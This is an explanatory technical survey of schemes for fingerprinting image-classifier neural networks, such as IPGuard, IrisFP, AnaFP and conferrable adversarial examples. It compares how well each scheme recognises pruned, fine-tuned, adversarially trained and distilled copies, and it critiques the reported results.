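An owner can help a fingerprint survive changes to the model by simulating such changes while building it. In *High-Robustness, Low-Transferability Fingerprinting of Neural Networks*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021) started from random noise instead of a photograph and changed it until the source model assigned it to a randomly chosen class with near certainty, which places the input deep inside a class region. In a second version, they also added small random changes to the model's weights during the search, so that the input had to work on many slightly different models.

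A third version also filtered out the image's broadest patterns at every step. These make up only about 0.4% of an ImageNet picture's frequency components, but they matter most to classifiers in general.

The source model was VGG-16, and the independent model was VGG-19, a close relative that Wang and colleagues chose as the worst case. The matching rates follow from the scores they report:

| How the inputs were made | VGG-19 | Copy with 40% of weights pruned | Copy with 80% pruned |
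|---|---|---|---|
| Plain search | 47% | 60% | 25% |
| Weight changes up to 0.001 | 60% | 90% | 60% |
| Weight changes up to 0.007 | 95% | 99% | 98% |
| Filter, weight changes up to 0.001 | 24% | 89% | 56% |
| Filter, weight changes up to 0.007 | 98% | 100% | 100% |

With the plain search, the independent model matched more often than the heavily pruned copy did, so no threshold could separate them correctly. Larger weight changes made the fingerprint match even after almost any pruning, but also made it match VGG-19 almost every time. An input that works on a wide enough range of altered models also works on unrelated ones.

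The filter improves the trade-off between matching copies and not matching independent models. With weight changes of up to 0.001, it cut the matches with VGG-19 by more than half and barely reduced those with the lightly pruned copy. This fits the finding by Wu and colleagues that networks share broad trends in the loss but not fine detail. On CIFAR-10, a well-chosen filter lowered the average match with 20 independent networks of the source model's architecture from 68% to 28%, which is still high for models that weren't copied from the source.

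### One perturbation for many images

A universal perturbation is a single pattern v that changes a model's answer on most images:

P( f(x + v) ≠ f(x) ) ≥ p, subject to ‖v‖ ≤ ξ

Peng, Li and colleagues (2022) argue in *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks Globally via Universal Adversarial Perturbations* that a perturbation of one image reflects only the decision boundary near that image, while a universal perturbation reflects the boundary as a whole. A universal perturbation is a single change, within a size limit, that fools the model on at least a required share of images. A model has many of them, and they lie mostly in a small set of directions. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, the directions for extracted copies differed from the source model's about a third as much as the directions for independent models did.

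An owner can't compute a suspect's universal perturbations without its weights. Peng and colleagues get around this by adding the source model's own perturbation to ordinary images and watching how the suspect reacts:

1. Compute v on the source model. In their experiments it changed the answer on more than 80% of images.
2. Sort the training images into 100 clusters, according to the activity they produce in the source model's last layer, and take one image from each cluster. This spreads the images over many parts of the boundary.
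3. Send each image to the suspect with and without v, and record the class probabilities: [f(x₁), f(x₁ + v), …, f(x₁₀₀), f(x₁₀₀ + v)].
4. Feed this record and the source model's own record to a small neural network, the encoder, which turns each into a vector. The angle between the two vectors gives a similarity score.

The owner first trains the encoder to place extracted copies near the source model, and independent models far from it. Peng and colleagues trained theirs on five of each.

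This scheme does not set a fixed distance from the boundary. Adding the same v can move one image far across the boundary and leave another just short of it, and the encoder uses the changes in all the probabilities. Peng and colleagues also tried the encoder with a separate perturbation for each image, of about the same size as v. These perturbations separated the scores of copies and independent models less clearly than v did, so the encoder alone does not account for the result.

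Peng and colleagues report AUCs of 1.0 on Fashion-MNIST, 1.0 on CIFAR-10 and 0.98 on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 0.83, 0.75 and 0.61 for IPGuard. On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues measured an AUC of only 0.850 for Peng's method, and Geng and colleagues measured 0.732. One reason may be the number of queries. Peng and colleagues say that an owner needs only 20 fingerprints, but each contains 100 images that the owner sends twice, which makes 4,000 queries. Geng and colleagues allowed every scheme 200 queries. They also used a different mix of copies, so the query count can't explain the whole difference.

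### A chain across several boundaries

Xu and colleagues' ADV-TRA (2024) replaces the isolated point with a trajectory. The owner starts from an ordinary image and perturbs it repeatedly, so that it passes through the regions of several classes. The points along the way make up the fingerprint.

An invented example shows why this might help. Suppose the source model's answers along a chain of six points are cat, dog, dog, frog, frog, ship. Pruning shifts the boundary between dog and frog slightly, so a pruned copy answers cat, dog, dog, dog, frog, ship and still matches on five of the six points. An independent model might answer cat, cat, dog, bird, bird, bird and match on only two. A chain can therefore tolerate a small shift in any one boundary, but a suspect model still needs to have its regions in the right order to match well.

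In Geng and colleagues' tests, ADV-TRA caught a large share of copies under a strict limit on false accusations. But when they required it to catch nearly all copies, it also flagged many independent models. They attributed this to poor uniqueness, but it could equally mean that most copies matched well and a minority matched very badly. Adversarially trained copies are the likely minority, since ADV-TRA's AUC on them was 0.025 for CIFAR-10, so nearly every independent model matched better than they did.

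### Fingerprints meant to break

Sensitive samples, which He, Zhang and Lee introduced in 2019, are designed to detect changes to a model rather than survive them. The owner of a model on a rented server looks for inputs whose outputs change as soon as the weights do, and treats any changed output as a warning that someone may have tampered with the model. Pruning the model should therefore change these outputs.

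Wang and colleagues tried eight sensitive samples on pruned models and report a matching rate of only 0.04%. That figure can't be quite right, because they describe 25 pruned ImageNet models, which would give 200 answers, and a single match among those would be 0.5%. Perhaps they meant the fraction 0.04, or 4%, which would be 8 matches in 200. On either reading, sensitive samples can hardly ever be used to recognise a pruned copy.

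Wang and colleagues call this unreasonable, because pruning is a routine way to fit a model onto a phone. Their objection is fair if the owner wants to prove authorship, but it doesn't apply to a tamper alarm, which should go off when someone prunes the model without permission.

Two newer tamper detectors, IBSF (2024) and SDBF (2025), use inputs near the point where the boundaries of several classes meet. The model scores those classes almost equally on such inputs, so even a slight modification to the model may change its prediction.

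### Where all the boundaries meet

Geng and colleagues borrowed this location for a fingerprint that is supposed to survive. Their scheme, IrisFP, places each input near the meeting point of all the boundaries and then nudges it into one class. At the exact meeting point of C classes, the model would give each a probability of 1/C. IrisFP instead asks for

p(target class) = 1/C + b

p(every other class) = (1 − 1/C − b) / (C − 1)

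where b is the size of the nudge. (Geng and colleagues write τ for b.) For the ten classes of CIFAR-10 they set b to 0.2, so the target class gets 30% and each of the others about 7.8%. The owner adjusts the image until the source model's probabilities are close to these, with a penalty that keeps the perturbation small.

Geng and colleagues claim that this gives a larger margin without going deep into the target region. Measuring the margin in logits supports this. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so the margin here is ln(30/7.8), or about 1.35. An input between only two classes with the same gap in probability would have 61% and 39%, and its margin would be about 0.45. A modification therefore has to change the logits three times as much to raise a given class above the target class. But any of nine classes could now overtake the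 target, instead of only one, so the gain in survival is smaller than a factor of three.

The owner next turns each input into a group of slight variants and assigns each variant a randomly chosen target class, so that the source model puts nearly identical images into several different classes. An independent model is unlikely to switch between classes in the same pattern. In the main experiments, each group contained five images.

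The owner then discards the weak groups. This takes two sets of reference models, and Geng and colleagues used nine modified or extracted copies and nine independent models. For each group, they computed the average matching rate μ and its standard deviation σ within each set, and ranked the groups by Cohen's d, a standard measure of how well two sets of numbers separate:

d = (μ_copies − μ_independent) / √( (σ²_copies + σ²_independent) / 2 )

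They kept the 40 groups with the highest d, and gave each its own threshold:

θ = (μ_copies/σ_copies + μ_independent/σ_independent) / (1/σ_copies + 1/σ_independent)

If copies match a group at an average rate of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and independent models at 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.2, then d is about 3.8 and the threshold θ is (8 + 1)/(10 + 5), or 0.6. This is two standard deviations below the copies' average and two above the independent models' average, and the formula always puts the threshold equally many standard deviations from both. A suspect that gives the recorded answer on three of the five images therefore matches this group. The owner flags a suspect that matches enough of the 40 groups, and accuracy was best when the required share was 45% to 50%.

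IrisFP had a higher AUC than four earlier schemes in every overall comparison, of which these are a selection:

| Source model and data | IrisFP | Best earlier scheme |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.893 | 0.799 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0.916 | 0.806 |
| ResNet-18, Fashion-MNIST | 0.940 | 0.845 |
| ResNet-18, MNIST | 0.854 | 0.820 |
| MobileNet-V2, CIFAR-10 | 0.936 | 0.860 |
| ViT-B/16, Tiny-ImageNet | 0.887 | 0.832 |

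The meeting of the boundaries may have little to do with this success. Geng and colleagues also tested IrisFP with parts missing, and on CIFAR-10 the AUC rose like this:

| Version of IrisFP | AUC |
|---|---|
| Single inputs near the meeting point | 0.691 |
| The same, keeping only the best | 0.748 |
| Groups, keeping only the best, one threshold for all | 0.812 |
| Groups, keeping only the best, separate thresholds | 0.893 |

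Single inputs near the meeting point did only slightly better than IPGuard, which uses inputs near one boundary and scored 0.675 in the same experiment. Most of the improvement came from grouping, selection and thresholds. IPGuard has no selection step, and it might improve a lot if an owner filtered its inputs against reference models in the same way.

Selection also makes the result depend on the reference models. With one model in each reference set, the AUC for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 was 0.792, and with twelve it was 0.918. The reference copies came from fine-tuning, distillation and adversarial training, and half of the test copies came from the same methods. A thief who uses a different method might evade the fingerprint more easily.

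With 200 queries in total on CIFAR-100, groups of five worked better than pairs or groups of 20. The AUC was 0.872 for 100 pairs, 0.916 for 40 groups of five, and 0.842 for ten groups of 20.

### Calculating the distance

Yang and colleagues tried to calculate a suitable distance for each image. Their scheme, AnaFP, starts from an anchor, which is a training image x that the source model classifies correctly with a large margin. The Carlini–Wagner attack then finds approximately the smallest perturbation δ that changes the answer, so x + δ lies on the boundary. The owner stretches this perturbation by a factor τ and stores

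x* = x + τδ

with the source model's answer, y*. If τ is 1, the fingerprint is on the boundary. If τ is 2, it is as far beyond the boundary as the anchor was in front of it.

Yang and colleagues show that τ should satisfy

1 + 2ε/(c‖δ‖) < τ < m/(2L‖δ‖)

The symbols have these meanings:

- ‖δ‖ is the Euclidean length of the smallest perturbation.
- c is the size of the margin's gradient at the boundary. It measures how fast the new class pulls ahead of the old one as the image moves on.
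- ε is the largest change that any modification makes to any class score at x*. (It is a change in scores here, not a limit on the perturbation.)
- m is the smallest margin by which any independent model classifies the anchor correctly.
- L is the most that an independent model's scores can change per unit of distance between x and x*. Mathematicians call such a limit a Lipschitz constant.

The lower bound is about survival. Let h be the source model's score for the new class y* minus its score for the anchor's original class y. A modification can lower the first score by ε and raise the second by ε, so a copy still prefers y* if

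h(x*) > 2ε

At the boundary, h is zero. To estimate it a little further on, Yang and colleagues use a first-order approximation, which treats h as a straight slope near the boundary. The fingerprint lies (τ − 1)‖δ‖ beyond the boundary. The shortest path to a smooth boundary meets it at a right angle, so the image moves in the direction in which h rises fastest, and

h(x*) ≈ (τ − 1) · c · ‖δ‖

This has to exceed 2ε, which gives τ > 1 + 2ε/(c‖δ‖).

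The upper bound is about uniqueness, and it involves no approximation. An independent model classifies the anchor correctly with a margin of at least m. The fingerprint is τ‖δ‖ away from the anchor, so no score can have changed by more than Lτ‖δ‖. In the worst case the correct class loses that much and a rival gains that much, and the margin that remains is at least

m − 2Lτ‖δ‖

The independent model keeps its original answer as long as this is positive, which gives τ < m/(2L‖δ‖).

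If ‖δ‖ = 0.5, c = 4, ε = 0.5, m = 6 and L = 3, the lower bound on τ is 1 + 1/2 = 1.5 and the upper bound is 6/3 = 2.0. At τ = 1.75, the source model's margin for the new class is about 0.75 × 4 × 0.5 = 1.5, and a modification can reduce it by at most 1.0. An independent model's margin for the original class falls from 6 to 0.75 at worst, so it still predicts the original class.

If thieves modify the model more heavily and ε is 1.2, the lower bound rises to 1 + 2.4/2 = 2.2. The upper bound is still 2.0, so no τ satisfies both conditions and the owner has to discard this anchor.

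A discarded anchor might still have worked, because the upper bound is stricter than necessary. It requires independent models to keep the original answer, though any answer other than y* would do. It also allows two scores to each change by the full Lτ‖δ‖, though L limits the combined change of all the scores. Accounting for this combined limit replaces the 2 in the upper bound with √2, which raises the limit in the example from 2.0 to about 2.8.

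### Why the interval is not a guarantee

Yang and colleagues state as a theorem that a fingerprint inside the interval is certain to survive and be unique, but the lower bound is approximate and can't support that certainty. If the source model's scores level off beyond the boundary, h(x*) will be smaller than the formula predicts. The proof also compares only the new class with the original one, and a modified copy might predict a third class.

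The larger problem is that nobody can measure the constants, because ε is defined over every copy that anyone might make, and m and L over every independent model that anyone might train. Yang and colleagues estimated all three from six copies and six independent models. They measured L only between the anchor and the boundary, although the fingerprint lies further out. Because ε depends on the fingerprint's position, which depends on τ, they tried 500 values of τ for each anchor and kept the one with the most room on both sides.

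Even with so few models, the worst-case estimates were too strict to use. So Yang and colleagues replaced the smallest margin and the largest L with less extreme values from the same models. A setting of 0.3/0.7, for instance, takes the value of m that 30% of the estimates fall below, and the value of L that 70% fall below. They got these results on CIFAR-10:

| Setting for m / L | Valid fingerprints | AUC |
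|---|---|---|
| 0.1/0.9 | 0 | – |
| 0.2/0.8 | 0 | – |
| 0.3/0.7 | 11 | 0.848 |
| 0.4/0.6 | 33 | 0.906 |
| 0.5/0.5 | 56 | 0.957 |
| 0.6/0.4 | 103 | 0.959 |
| 0.7/0.3 | 228 | 0.951 |
| 0.8/0.2 | 428 | 0.938 |
| 0.9/0.1 | 1,158 | 0.896 |

The two strictest settings left no valid fingerprints. The 0.3/0.7 setting left 11, so a single odd answer moves the matching rate by nine percentage points. The AUC was highest in the middle of the table and fell at the loosest settings, which let in many poor fingerprints. Yang and colleagues write that every setting from 0.5/0.5 onwards gave an AUC above 0.950, but the last two rows of their table show 0.938 and 0.896.

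For their main CIFAR-10 experiments, they used 0.5/0.5, the median of both constants. Half of the six independent models then have a smaller margin at the anchor than the formula assumes, so the bound doesn't cover even all the models used to calculate the constants. They advise starting with strict settings and loosening them until 20 to 100 fingerprints remain. At that point the interval is still useful for ranking inputs, but it no longer provides a guarantee.

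The source model's margin does seem to rank anchors well. Anchors with a margin below 2.5 gave no valid fingerprints, those between 2.5 and 5 gave three, with an AUC of 0.791, and those above 5 gave 57, with an AUC of 0.958. This pattern fits the formula if images that are easy for the source model are also easy for other models, since a larger m leaves more room for τ. Yang and colleagues also compared rules for choosing the distance. Rules that kept τ inside the interval did better than giving every fingerprint the same gap in probability, which did better than enforcing only one of the two bounds. So the right distance probably differs from image to image, and a single setting for all of them, like IPGuard's k, loses some accuracy.

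On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 as the source model, AnaFP had an AUC of 0.957 and IrisFP 0.893. These figures come from different sets of copies and independent models, and the IrisFP set was apparently harder. ADV-TRA, for example, had an AUC of 0.878 in the AnaFP experiments and 0.799 in the IrisFP ones. That difference is larger than the one between AnaFP and IrisFP, so we can't tell from these figures which is better. The same four researchers developed both schemes, but neither paper compares them.

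## Do fingerprints survive when a copied model's weights are modified?

AnaFP's AUC of 0.957 on CIFAR-10 covers copies made in very different ways. Yang and colleagues also tested each kind of modification separately. All seven schemes they compared recognised copies that had only been pruned, but some did little better than chance on copies that had been trained further.

They modified a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, making 20 copies with each method, and compared every group with the same 120 independent models from ten architectures. Three of the schemes are new here. AKH uses images that the source model already misclassifies. MarginFinger and GMFIP train a generator network to produce the inputs, and MarginFinger also controls how far they lie from the decision boundary. These are the AUCs:

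| Scheme | Pruning | Fine-tuning | Noise, then fine-tuning | Pruning, then fine-tuning | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnaFP | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.978 | 0.989 | 0.983 |
| ADV-TRA | 1.000 | 0.923 | 0.895 | 0.857 | 0.742 |
| Universal perturbation | 1.000 | 0.868 | 0.870 | 0.876 | 0.783 |
| AKH | 0.999 | 0.848 | 0.716 | 0.701 | 0.627 |
| GMFIP | 0.999 | 0.779 | 0.858 | 0.819 | 0.711 |
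| IPGuard | 0.999 | 0.741 | 0.679 | 0.671 | 0.616 |
| MarginFinger | 1.000 | 0.658 | 0.586 | 0.638 | 0.672 |

An AUC of 0.979 means that, on average, two or three of the 120 independent models match better than a fine-tuned copy does. With IPGuard's AUC of 0.741, about 31 do.

### Pruning without retraining

Yang and colleagues removed between 10% and 90% of the weights, in steps of ten percentage points, and did not retrain the copies. Every scheme scored at least 0.999, including MarginFinger, which did worst under fine-tuning. The 20 copies may not have varied much, though. If pruning always removes the smallest weights, changing the random seed doesn't change which weights are removed, so nine pruning rates produce only nine different copies.

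The near-perfect scores also depend on the network and the task. On CIFAR-100, with the same architecture and pruning rates, AUCs ranged from 0.737 for MarginFinger to 0.963 for AnaFP. A ResNet-18 probably needs fewer of its weights to distinguish ten classes than to distinguish 100. Geng and colleagues applied the same pruning rates to ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, and the five schemes they tested scored between 0.679 and 0.829.

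A stolen copy is useful only if it still works. Yang and colleagues call all their modifications "performance-preserving", but they report no accuracy for any modified copy. The description is doubtful for the heaviest pruning, since Zhao and colleagues found that accuracy fell quickly once a network had too few weights left. But a badly damaged network probably wouldn't reproduce the source model's unusual answers, so the near-perfect AUCs suggest that most of the pruned copies still behaved much like the original. Copies with half their weights removed were probably still useful, but those with 90% removed may not have been.

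### Further training

Fine-tuned copies should be more useful to a thief, and the schemes differ most on them. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned for 200 passes through the data at a learning rate that started at 0.01, compared with 600 passes starting at 0.1 for the source model. Continued training on the same task at a lower rate usually preserves accuracy, so these copies were probably about as accurate as the original. The schemes' AUCs on them ranged from 0.658 to 0.979.

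In the noise experiment, Yang and colleagues added random changes to the weights before fine-tuning, with a typical size of only 9% of the weights' standard deviation. In the linear example, noise of that size would leave the cosine between the old and new weights at about 0.996, so the fine-tuning should account for most of the modification. AnaFP and the universal perturbation did score almost the same with and without the noise, but AKH fell from 0.848 to 0.716 and GMFIP rose from 0.779 to 0.858. Small changes can grow as they pass through a deep network, which might explain AKH's fall. But extra damage to a copy should not make it easier to recognise, so a gap of 0.1 between two entries in the table could be partly chance.

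A scheme's overall AUC should equal the average of its separate AUCs if the test uses equally many copies of each kind and the same independent models throughout. For ADV-TRA, the average over the five columns above and distillation is 0.846, but the overall AUC is 0.878. For AKH, the average is 0.751 and the overall AUC is 0.723. The separate and overall AUCs may come from different runs, which is another reason to give small differences in ranking little weight.

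AnaFP's lead under fine-tuning is too large to dismiss in this way, but the comparison favours AnaFP. Yang and colleagues, who designed the scheme, used six copies made by fine-tuning and distillation to help choose its fingerprints, while IPGuard's fingerprints were chosen without such copies. The test copies had different random seeds, but three of the five columns involve fine-tuning, so AnaFP's fingerprints were chosen using examples of the main modification tested.

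How much this helped is uncertain. AnaFP also did well on pruned and adversarially trained copies, although neither kind was among the six. Yang and colleagues also found that basing the calculation on a less extreme change in the copies' scores, instead of the largest, made little difference, whereas the corresponding settings for independent models mattered a great deal. AnaFP's performance may therefore depend more on its six independent models, which let it discard inputs likely to cause false matches, than on its examples of fine-tuning. When the pool contained only fine-tuned copies and independent models with the source model's architecture, AnaFP's overall AUC was 0.912, still higher than any rival's.

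AnaFP also led on CIFAR-100, but by a smaller margin. Under fine-tuning it scored 0.954, compared with 0.904 for ADV-TRA and 0.852 for the universal perturbation. A fairer comparison would let every scheme filter its inputs with the same reference models. Without such a comparison, the table shows AnaFP works well as a complete system, but not how much of its advantage comes from calculating the distance to the boundary.

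### Why IPGuard does so badly here and so well elsewhere

IPGuard's AUC of 0.741 under fine-tuning seems to conflict with two other evaluations. In one of them, the original tests by Cao and colleagues, every copy, including the fine-tuned ones, matched the fingerprint far better than any independent model did.

The other favourable result comes from *NaturalFinger* (Yang and Lai, 2023), which built a benchmark of 154 CIFAR-10 models. It paired each modified copy with a "mirror" model, made by applying the same modification to an independent ResNet-18. The source model and that ResNet-18 were trained on different halves of the training images. After fine-tuning, the copy's matching rate for IPGuard was more than 95 percentage points higher than the mirror model's.

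| | Yang and colleagues | Yang and Lai |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 200 passes | 10 passes |
| Learning rate | 0.01, then falling | 0.005 |
| Independent models | 120, from ten architectures | A mirror model for each copy |
| Measure | AUC | Difference in matching rate |
| IPGuard's result | 0.741 | Over 95 points |

The different measures can't explain the conflict. A difference of more than 95 points requires the copy to match on more than 95% of inputs and its mirror on fewer than 5%. Every fine-tuned copy showed such a difference, so the AUC for those copies and their mirrors would be 1.0.

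The independent models probably aren't the main cause either. Yang and colleagues used the same 120 independent models for every modification, and IPGuard scored 0.999 against them when the copies were only pruned. Its score must have dropped because the fine-tuned copies matched the source model on fewer inputs. But the choice of independent models could have made the drop larger. Mirror models share no training images with the source model, so they may be unusually easy to tell apart from it. If the independent models in the larger test matched the source fairly often, even a modest loss of matches among the copies would make the two groups' match rates overlap a lot.

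The amount of training is the most likely explanation. Yang and Lai fine-tuned each copy for ten passes over 5,000 images, half of the CIFAR-10 test set, so each copy processed 50,000 images. If Yang and colleagues used all 50,000 training images, each of their copies processed ten million, or 200 times as many, and at a higher initial learning rate. Their results for handwritten digits also support this explanation. They fine-tuned a different kind of network on the digits for only 30 passes at a learning rate of 0.001, and IPGuard scored 0.983, higher than the 0.924 it scored on pruned copies.

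The way Yang and colleagues set up IPGuard may also have contributed to its AUC of 0.741, since a poor choice of its distance setting, k, would make the inputs fragile. IPGuard's AUC varied widely over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.113, compared with 0.008 for AnaFP.

IPGuard therefore seems reliable against a thief who fine-tunes the copy briefly, but not against one who trains it for a long time. The longer training took a third as many passes over the data as training the source model. That is little compute for a ResNet-18, but for a large model it would use up much of the compute the thief hoped to save by copying.

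### Lighter changes in other tests

Yang and Lai fine-tuned their copies in four ways. They trained either the last layer or the whole network, with the last layer either kept as it was or first reset to random values. IPGuard kept its 95-point lead in all four cases. Replacing the final layer for the same task therefore does little to remove a fingerprint, as expected when the encoder still produces the same features.

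Pruning followed by ten passes of fine-tuning did more damage. The difference between copies and mirror models shrank for every scheme as Yang and Lai pruned more of the weights. Their own scheme, NaturalFinger, kept a difference of about 90 points until they pruned more than 70% of the weights, as did MetaV. MetaV uses optimised noisy images and trains a second classifier to interpret the models' outputs. NaturalFinger uses a generator to make realistic pictures that copies and independent models classify differently, such as a green bird that copies classify as a bird and independent models classify as a frog.

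Only NaturalFinger kept a difference of more than 75 points under the strongest weight noise, again followed by fine-tuning. Yang and Lai chose its pictures using eight copies and eight independent models, so it too benefits from reference models. They gave the other schemes the same models, which makes their comparison fairer than the one in the AnaFP experiments, but not every scheme is designed to use them.

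Peng and colleagues tried similar changes on copies extracted from a Fashion-MNIST classifier. They pruned 20% to 60% of the weights, rounded the weights to 8 bits, or fine-tuned for ten iterations. The similarity score, where 1 is a perfect match, always stayed above 0.88. The extracted copies never had the source model's weights, so the fingerprint had to survive both extraction and modification, but each modification was mild. Like IPGuard's good results, these scores are no evidence that the fingerprint would survive 200 passes of training.

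### Adversarial training of a stolen copy

Fine-tuning changes a copy's answers to the fingerprint as a side effect, but adversarial training teaches the copy not to make the kind of mistake the fingerprint records.

In the linear example, the copy originally changes its answer when the step is longer than 1.05, and the independent model when it is longer than 2. If adversarial training moves the copy's boundary from distance 1 to 1.6, the copy needs a step of 1.6/0.95, or about 1.7. A fingerprint with a step of 1.2 then no longer matches the copy, but one with a step of 1.8 still matches the copy and not the independent model. If the boundary moves to 2.2 instead, the copy needs a step of about 2.3, and a fingerprint with a step of 2.1 matches the independent model but not the copy.

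In the last case, the AUC can fall below 0.5 because the adversarially trained copy resists the perturbation better than an ordinary independent model does, and so looks less like a copy. The owner can't fix this by accusing models with unusually few matches, because an innocent company may also use adversarial training.

Yang and Lai isolated this effect by using the same 5,000 images and ten passes as for ordinary fine-tuning, but replacing some or all of the images with perturbed versions, in which each pixel could change by at most 8 out of 255. Ordinary fine-tuning had left IPGuard's lead above 95 points. As the share of perturbed images increased, the copies' matching rates for IPGuard and MetaV dropped to zero. NaturalFinger's inputs are not adversarial perturbations, and copies matched them only slightly less often than before.

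The fingerprint of Lukas and colleagues has the same weakness, even though they selected perturbations that transfer to copies. Dong, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *Fingerprinting Multi-Exit Deep Neural Network Models via Inference Time*, reproduced the fingerprint and found that adversarial training defeated it within a few passes.

Peng and colleagues' universal perturbation survived longer, but they tested it on extracted copies. They trained each copy for up to 270 iterations, adding 128 new perturbed images per iteration. The similarity score started to fall from 0.99 after about 120 iterations, and was still high at 0.89. After 270, the copies showed no perceptible gap from the independent models, but their utility had dropped by 0.17. If that means 17 percentage points of accuracy, few thieves would accept the loss.

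Peng and colleagues conclude that a thief must choose between keeping the model useful and escaping detection. This was true of their procedure, but another might harm the model less. Yang and colleagues trained copies on a mix of ordinary and perturbed images, which usually helps a model keep its accuracy. The universal perturbation's AUC on those copies was 0.783, so it often failed to distinguish them from independent models. Without the copies' accuracies, it is unclear how much this training reduced their usefulness.

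### AnaFP under adversarial training

AnaFP scored 0.983 on adversarially trained copies, 0.2 higher than any other scheme in its comparison. Its fingerprints probably survive because both the original images and the finished inputs are further from the boundary. The original images have a logit margin of at least 8, so changing the source model's answer generally takes a larger perturbation, and AnaFP then stretches that perturbation. In the linear example, AnaFP would store a fingerprint at 1.8, while a scheme that stays close to the boundary might store one at 1.2. Moving the copy's boundary to 1.6 would defeat the fingerprint at 1.2 but not the one at 1.8.

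Distance can't be the whole explanation, because MarginFinger also controls it and scored only 0.672. A longer perturbation is also more likely to fool independent models. AnaFP limits this risk by checking each image against its reference models. Yang and colleagues compared several rules for choosing the distance but did not compare them separately on adversarially trained copies, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

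A stronger dose of adversarial training might also defeat AnaFP. Geng and colleagues tested some of the same schemes on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The AUCs for adversarially trained copies were very different:

| Scheme | AnaFP experiments | IrisFP experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Universal perturbation | 0.783 | 0.346 |
| ADV-TRA | 0.742 | 0.025 |
| AKH | 0.627 | 0.531 |
| IPGuard | 0.616 | 0.511 |
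| AnaFP | 0.983 | – |
| IrisFP | – | 0.929 |

Every scheme tested in both sets of experiments did worse in the second. The copies in both sets were trained on a mixture of ordinary and perturbed images, but those in the second may have been trained on larger perturbations or for longer. ADV-TRA's score of 0.025 resembles the linear example with the boundary moved out to 2.2, where the independent model matches the fingerprint and the copy doesn't. AnaFP has no score from the second set, and its 0.983 may not hold under those conditions.

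Three of IrisFP's nine reference copies were adversarially trained, an advantage AnaFP lacked. Even so, its AUC for recognising such copies was only 0.758 on CIFAR-100, 0.545 on Tiny-ImageNet and 0.704 on MNIST, where the universal perturbation reached 0.946. No scheme in these experiments recognised adversarially trained copies reliably on every dataset.

### Measuring time instead of answers

Dong and colleagues avoid the problem by ignoring the model's answers. They work with multi-exit networks, which have extra classifiers at several depths and stop as soon as one of them is confident enough. An easy photograph may leave after a few layers, while a difficult one goes all the way through. Let f₁, …, fₙ be the probabilities at the n exits, and u the distribution that gives every class the same probability. The owner perturbs an image to make

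D(f₁, u) + … + D(fₙ₋₁, u) − D(fₙ, u)

small, where D measures the difference between two distributions. This leaves every early exit undecided and the last one confident, so the image takes as long as possible to process. In one of their examples, 60% of ordinary images left within 80% of the longest processing time, but every fingerprint image went through all the layers.

A copy should be slow on the same images, whichever class it gives them. Dong and colleagues argue that adversarial training doesn't remove the fingerprint, because it corrects the model's answers and not its processing times. They average each image's time over ten runs to reduce random variation. The method works only on multi-exit networks. It also assumes the thief wants to keep the early exits, because a network without them takes about the same time on every image.

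These experiments all use general-purpose modifications. Researchers have also developed methods specifically to remove fingerprints, so a thief who uses one may succeed more often than these results suggest.

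## Can a fingerprint identify a new model trained on the source model's outputs?

A fingerprint can identify some extracted copies, but much less reliably than it identifies modified ones. On CIFAR-10, AnaFP's AUC was at least 0.978 for every kind of modified copy, but only 0.756 for copies made by distillation. An extracted copy starts from random weights, so it can inherit only what it learns from the source model's outputs.

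### How a copy inherits mistakes

*Are You Stealing My Model?* (Guan, Liang and He, 2022) splits the CIFAR-10 training images into halves of 25,000, one for the owner and one for the thief. The source model classifies 87.3% of new images correctly, so a thief who uses it to label the second half gets about 3,200 wrong labels.

The source model's mistakes follow patterns that a copy can learn. For example, if the source model labels most white cats on snow "dog", the copy will tend to do the same, while an independent model puts its boundary between cats and dogs somewhere else. A small perturbation to a similar image could then make the source model and its copy classify it as "dog" while the independent model still classifies it as "cat".

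A thief who receives probabilities learns more than one who receives only labels. In distillation, the thief often divides the scores by a number T, the temperature, before applying softmax. Suppose the source model gives a picture scores of 12 for "cat", 4 for "dog" and 2 for "truck". At T = 1 the probabilities are 0.9996, 0.0003 and 0.00005, so training the copy on them is almost the same as training it on the label "cat". At T = 20 they are 0.44, 0.29 and 0.27, so the copy is also trained to give "dog" a slightly higher probability than "truck" for this picture.

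A copy should also inherit less, and so be harder to recognise, if the thief sends the owner's training images instead of new ones. After hundreds of passes through its training data, a network usually gets nearly all of those images right. Its answers are then almost identical to the true labels, so the copy's training set is almost identical to an independent model's.

### The conferrable hypothesis

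Lukas and colleagues proposed that some perturbations transfer to copies of a model, with the recorded wrong class, and to no other models. They call these conferrable adversarial examples, because the source model confers the weakness on its copies. Their score, introduced earlier, measures how close a perturbed image x comes to this ideal for a class t:

score(x, t) = Transfer(copies, x, t) × (1 − Transfer(independent models, x, t))

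where Transfer is the share of a group of models that answer t.

Suppose the source model answers "dog" to a perturbed cat, and the owner tries the image on 18 copies and 18 independent models. Of the copies, 17 answer "dog". Of the independent models, three answer "dog", seven answer "frog" and eight still answer "cat". The score is

17/18 × (1 − 3/18) = 0.944 × 0.833 = 0.79

The perturbation fooled the seven models that answer "frog", but they don't lower the score because their wrong answer differs from the source model's. A perturbation scores zero if it makes all 36 networks answer "dog" or if it works on none of the copies.

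### Searching for conferrable perturbations

One could compute ordinary perturbations and keep those with high scores, but Lukas and colleagues search for high scores directly. They combine their 18 copies and 18 independent models into one large network, the ensemble. A count of answers has no useful gradient, so the ensemble uses average probabilities instead. For each class t it computes

C_t(x) = (copies' average probability of t) × (1 − independent models' average probability of t)

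The search starts from an ordinary image x and adjusts a perturbed version x′ to reduce a loss with three parts:

α · H(1, max over t of C_t(x′)) − β · H(f(x), f(x′)) + γ · H(f(x′), C(x′))

Here f gives the source model's probabilities, and α, β and γ are weights. H is the cross-entropy, which is small when its second argument agrees with its first.

- The first part is small when the ensemble gives some class a high value, meaning that the copies favour the class and the independent models don't.
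- The second part has a minus sign, so the search moves the source model's output away from its original answer.
- The third part brings the source model's answer into line with the class that the ensemble favours.

Without the third part, the search could find an image that the copies classify as "dog" but the source model classifies as "frog", which would be useless as a record of the source model's behaviour.

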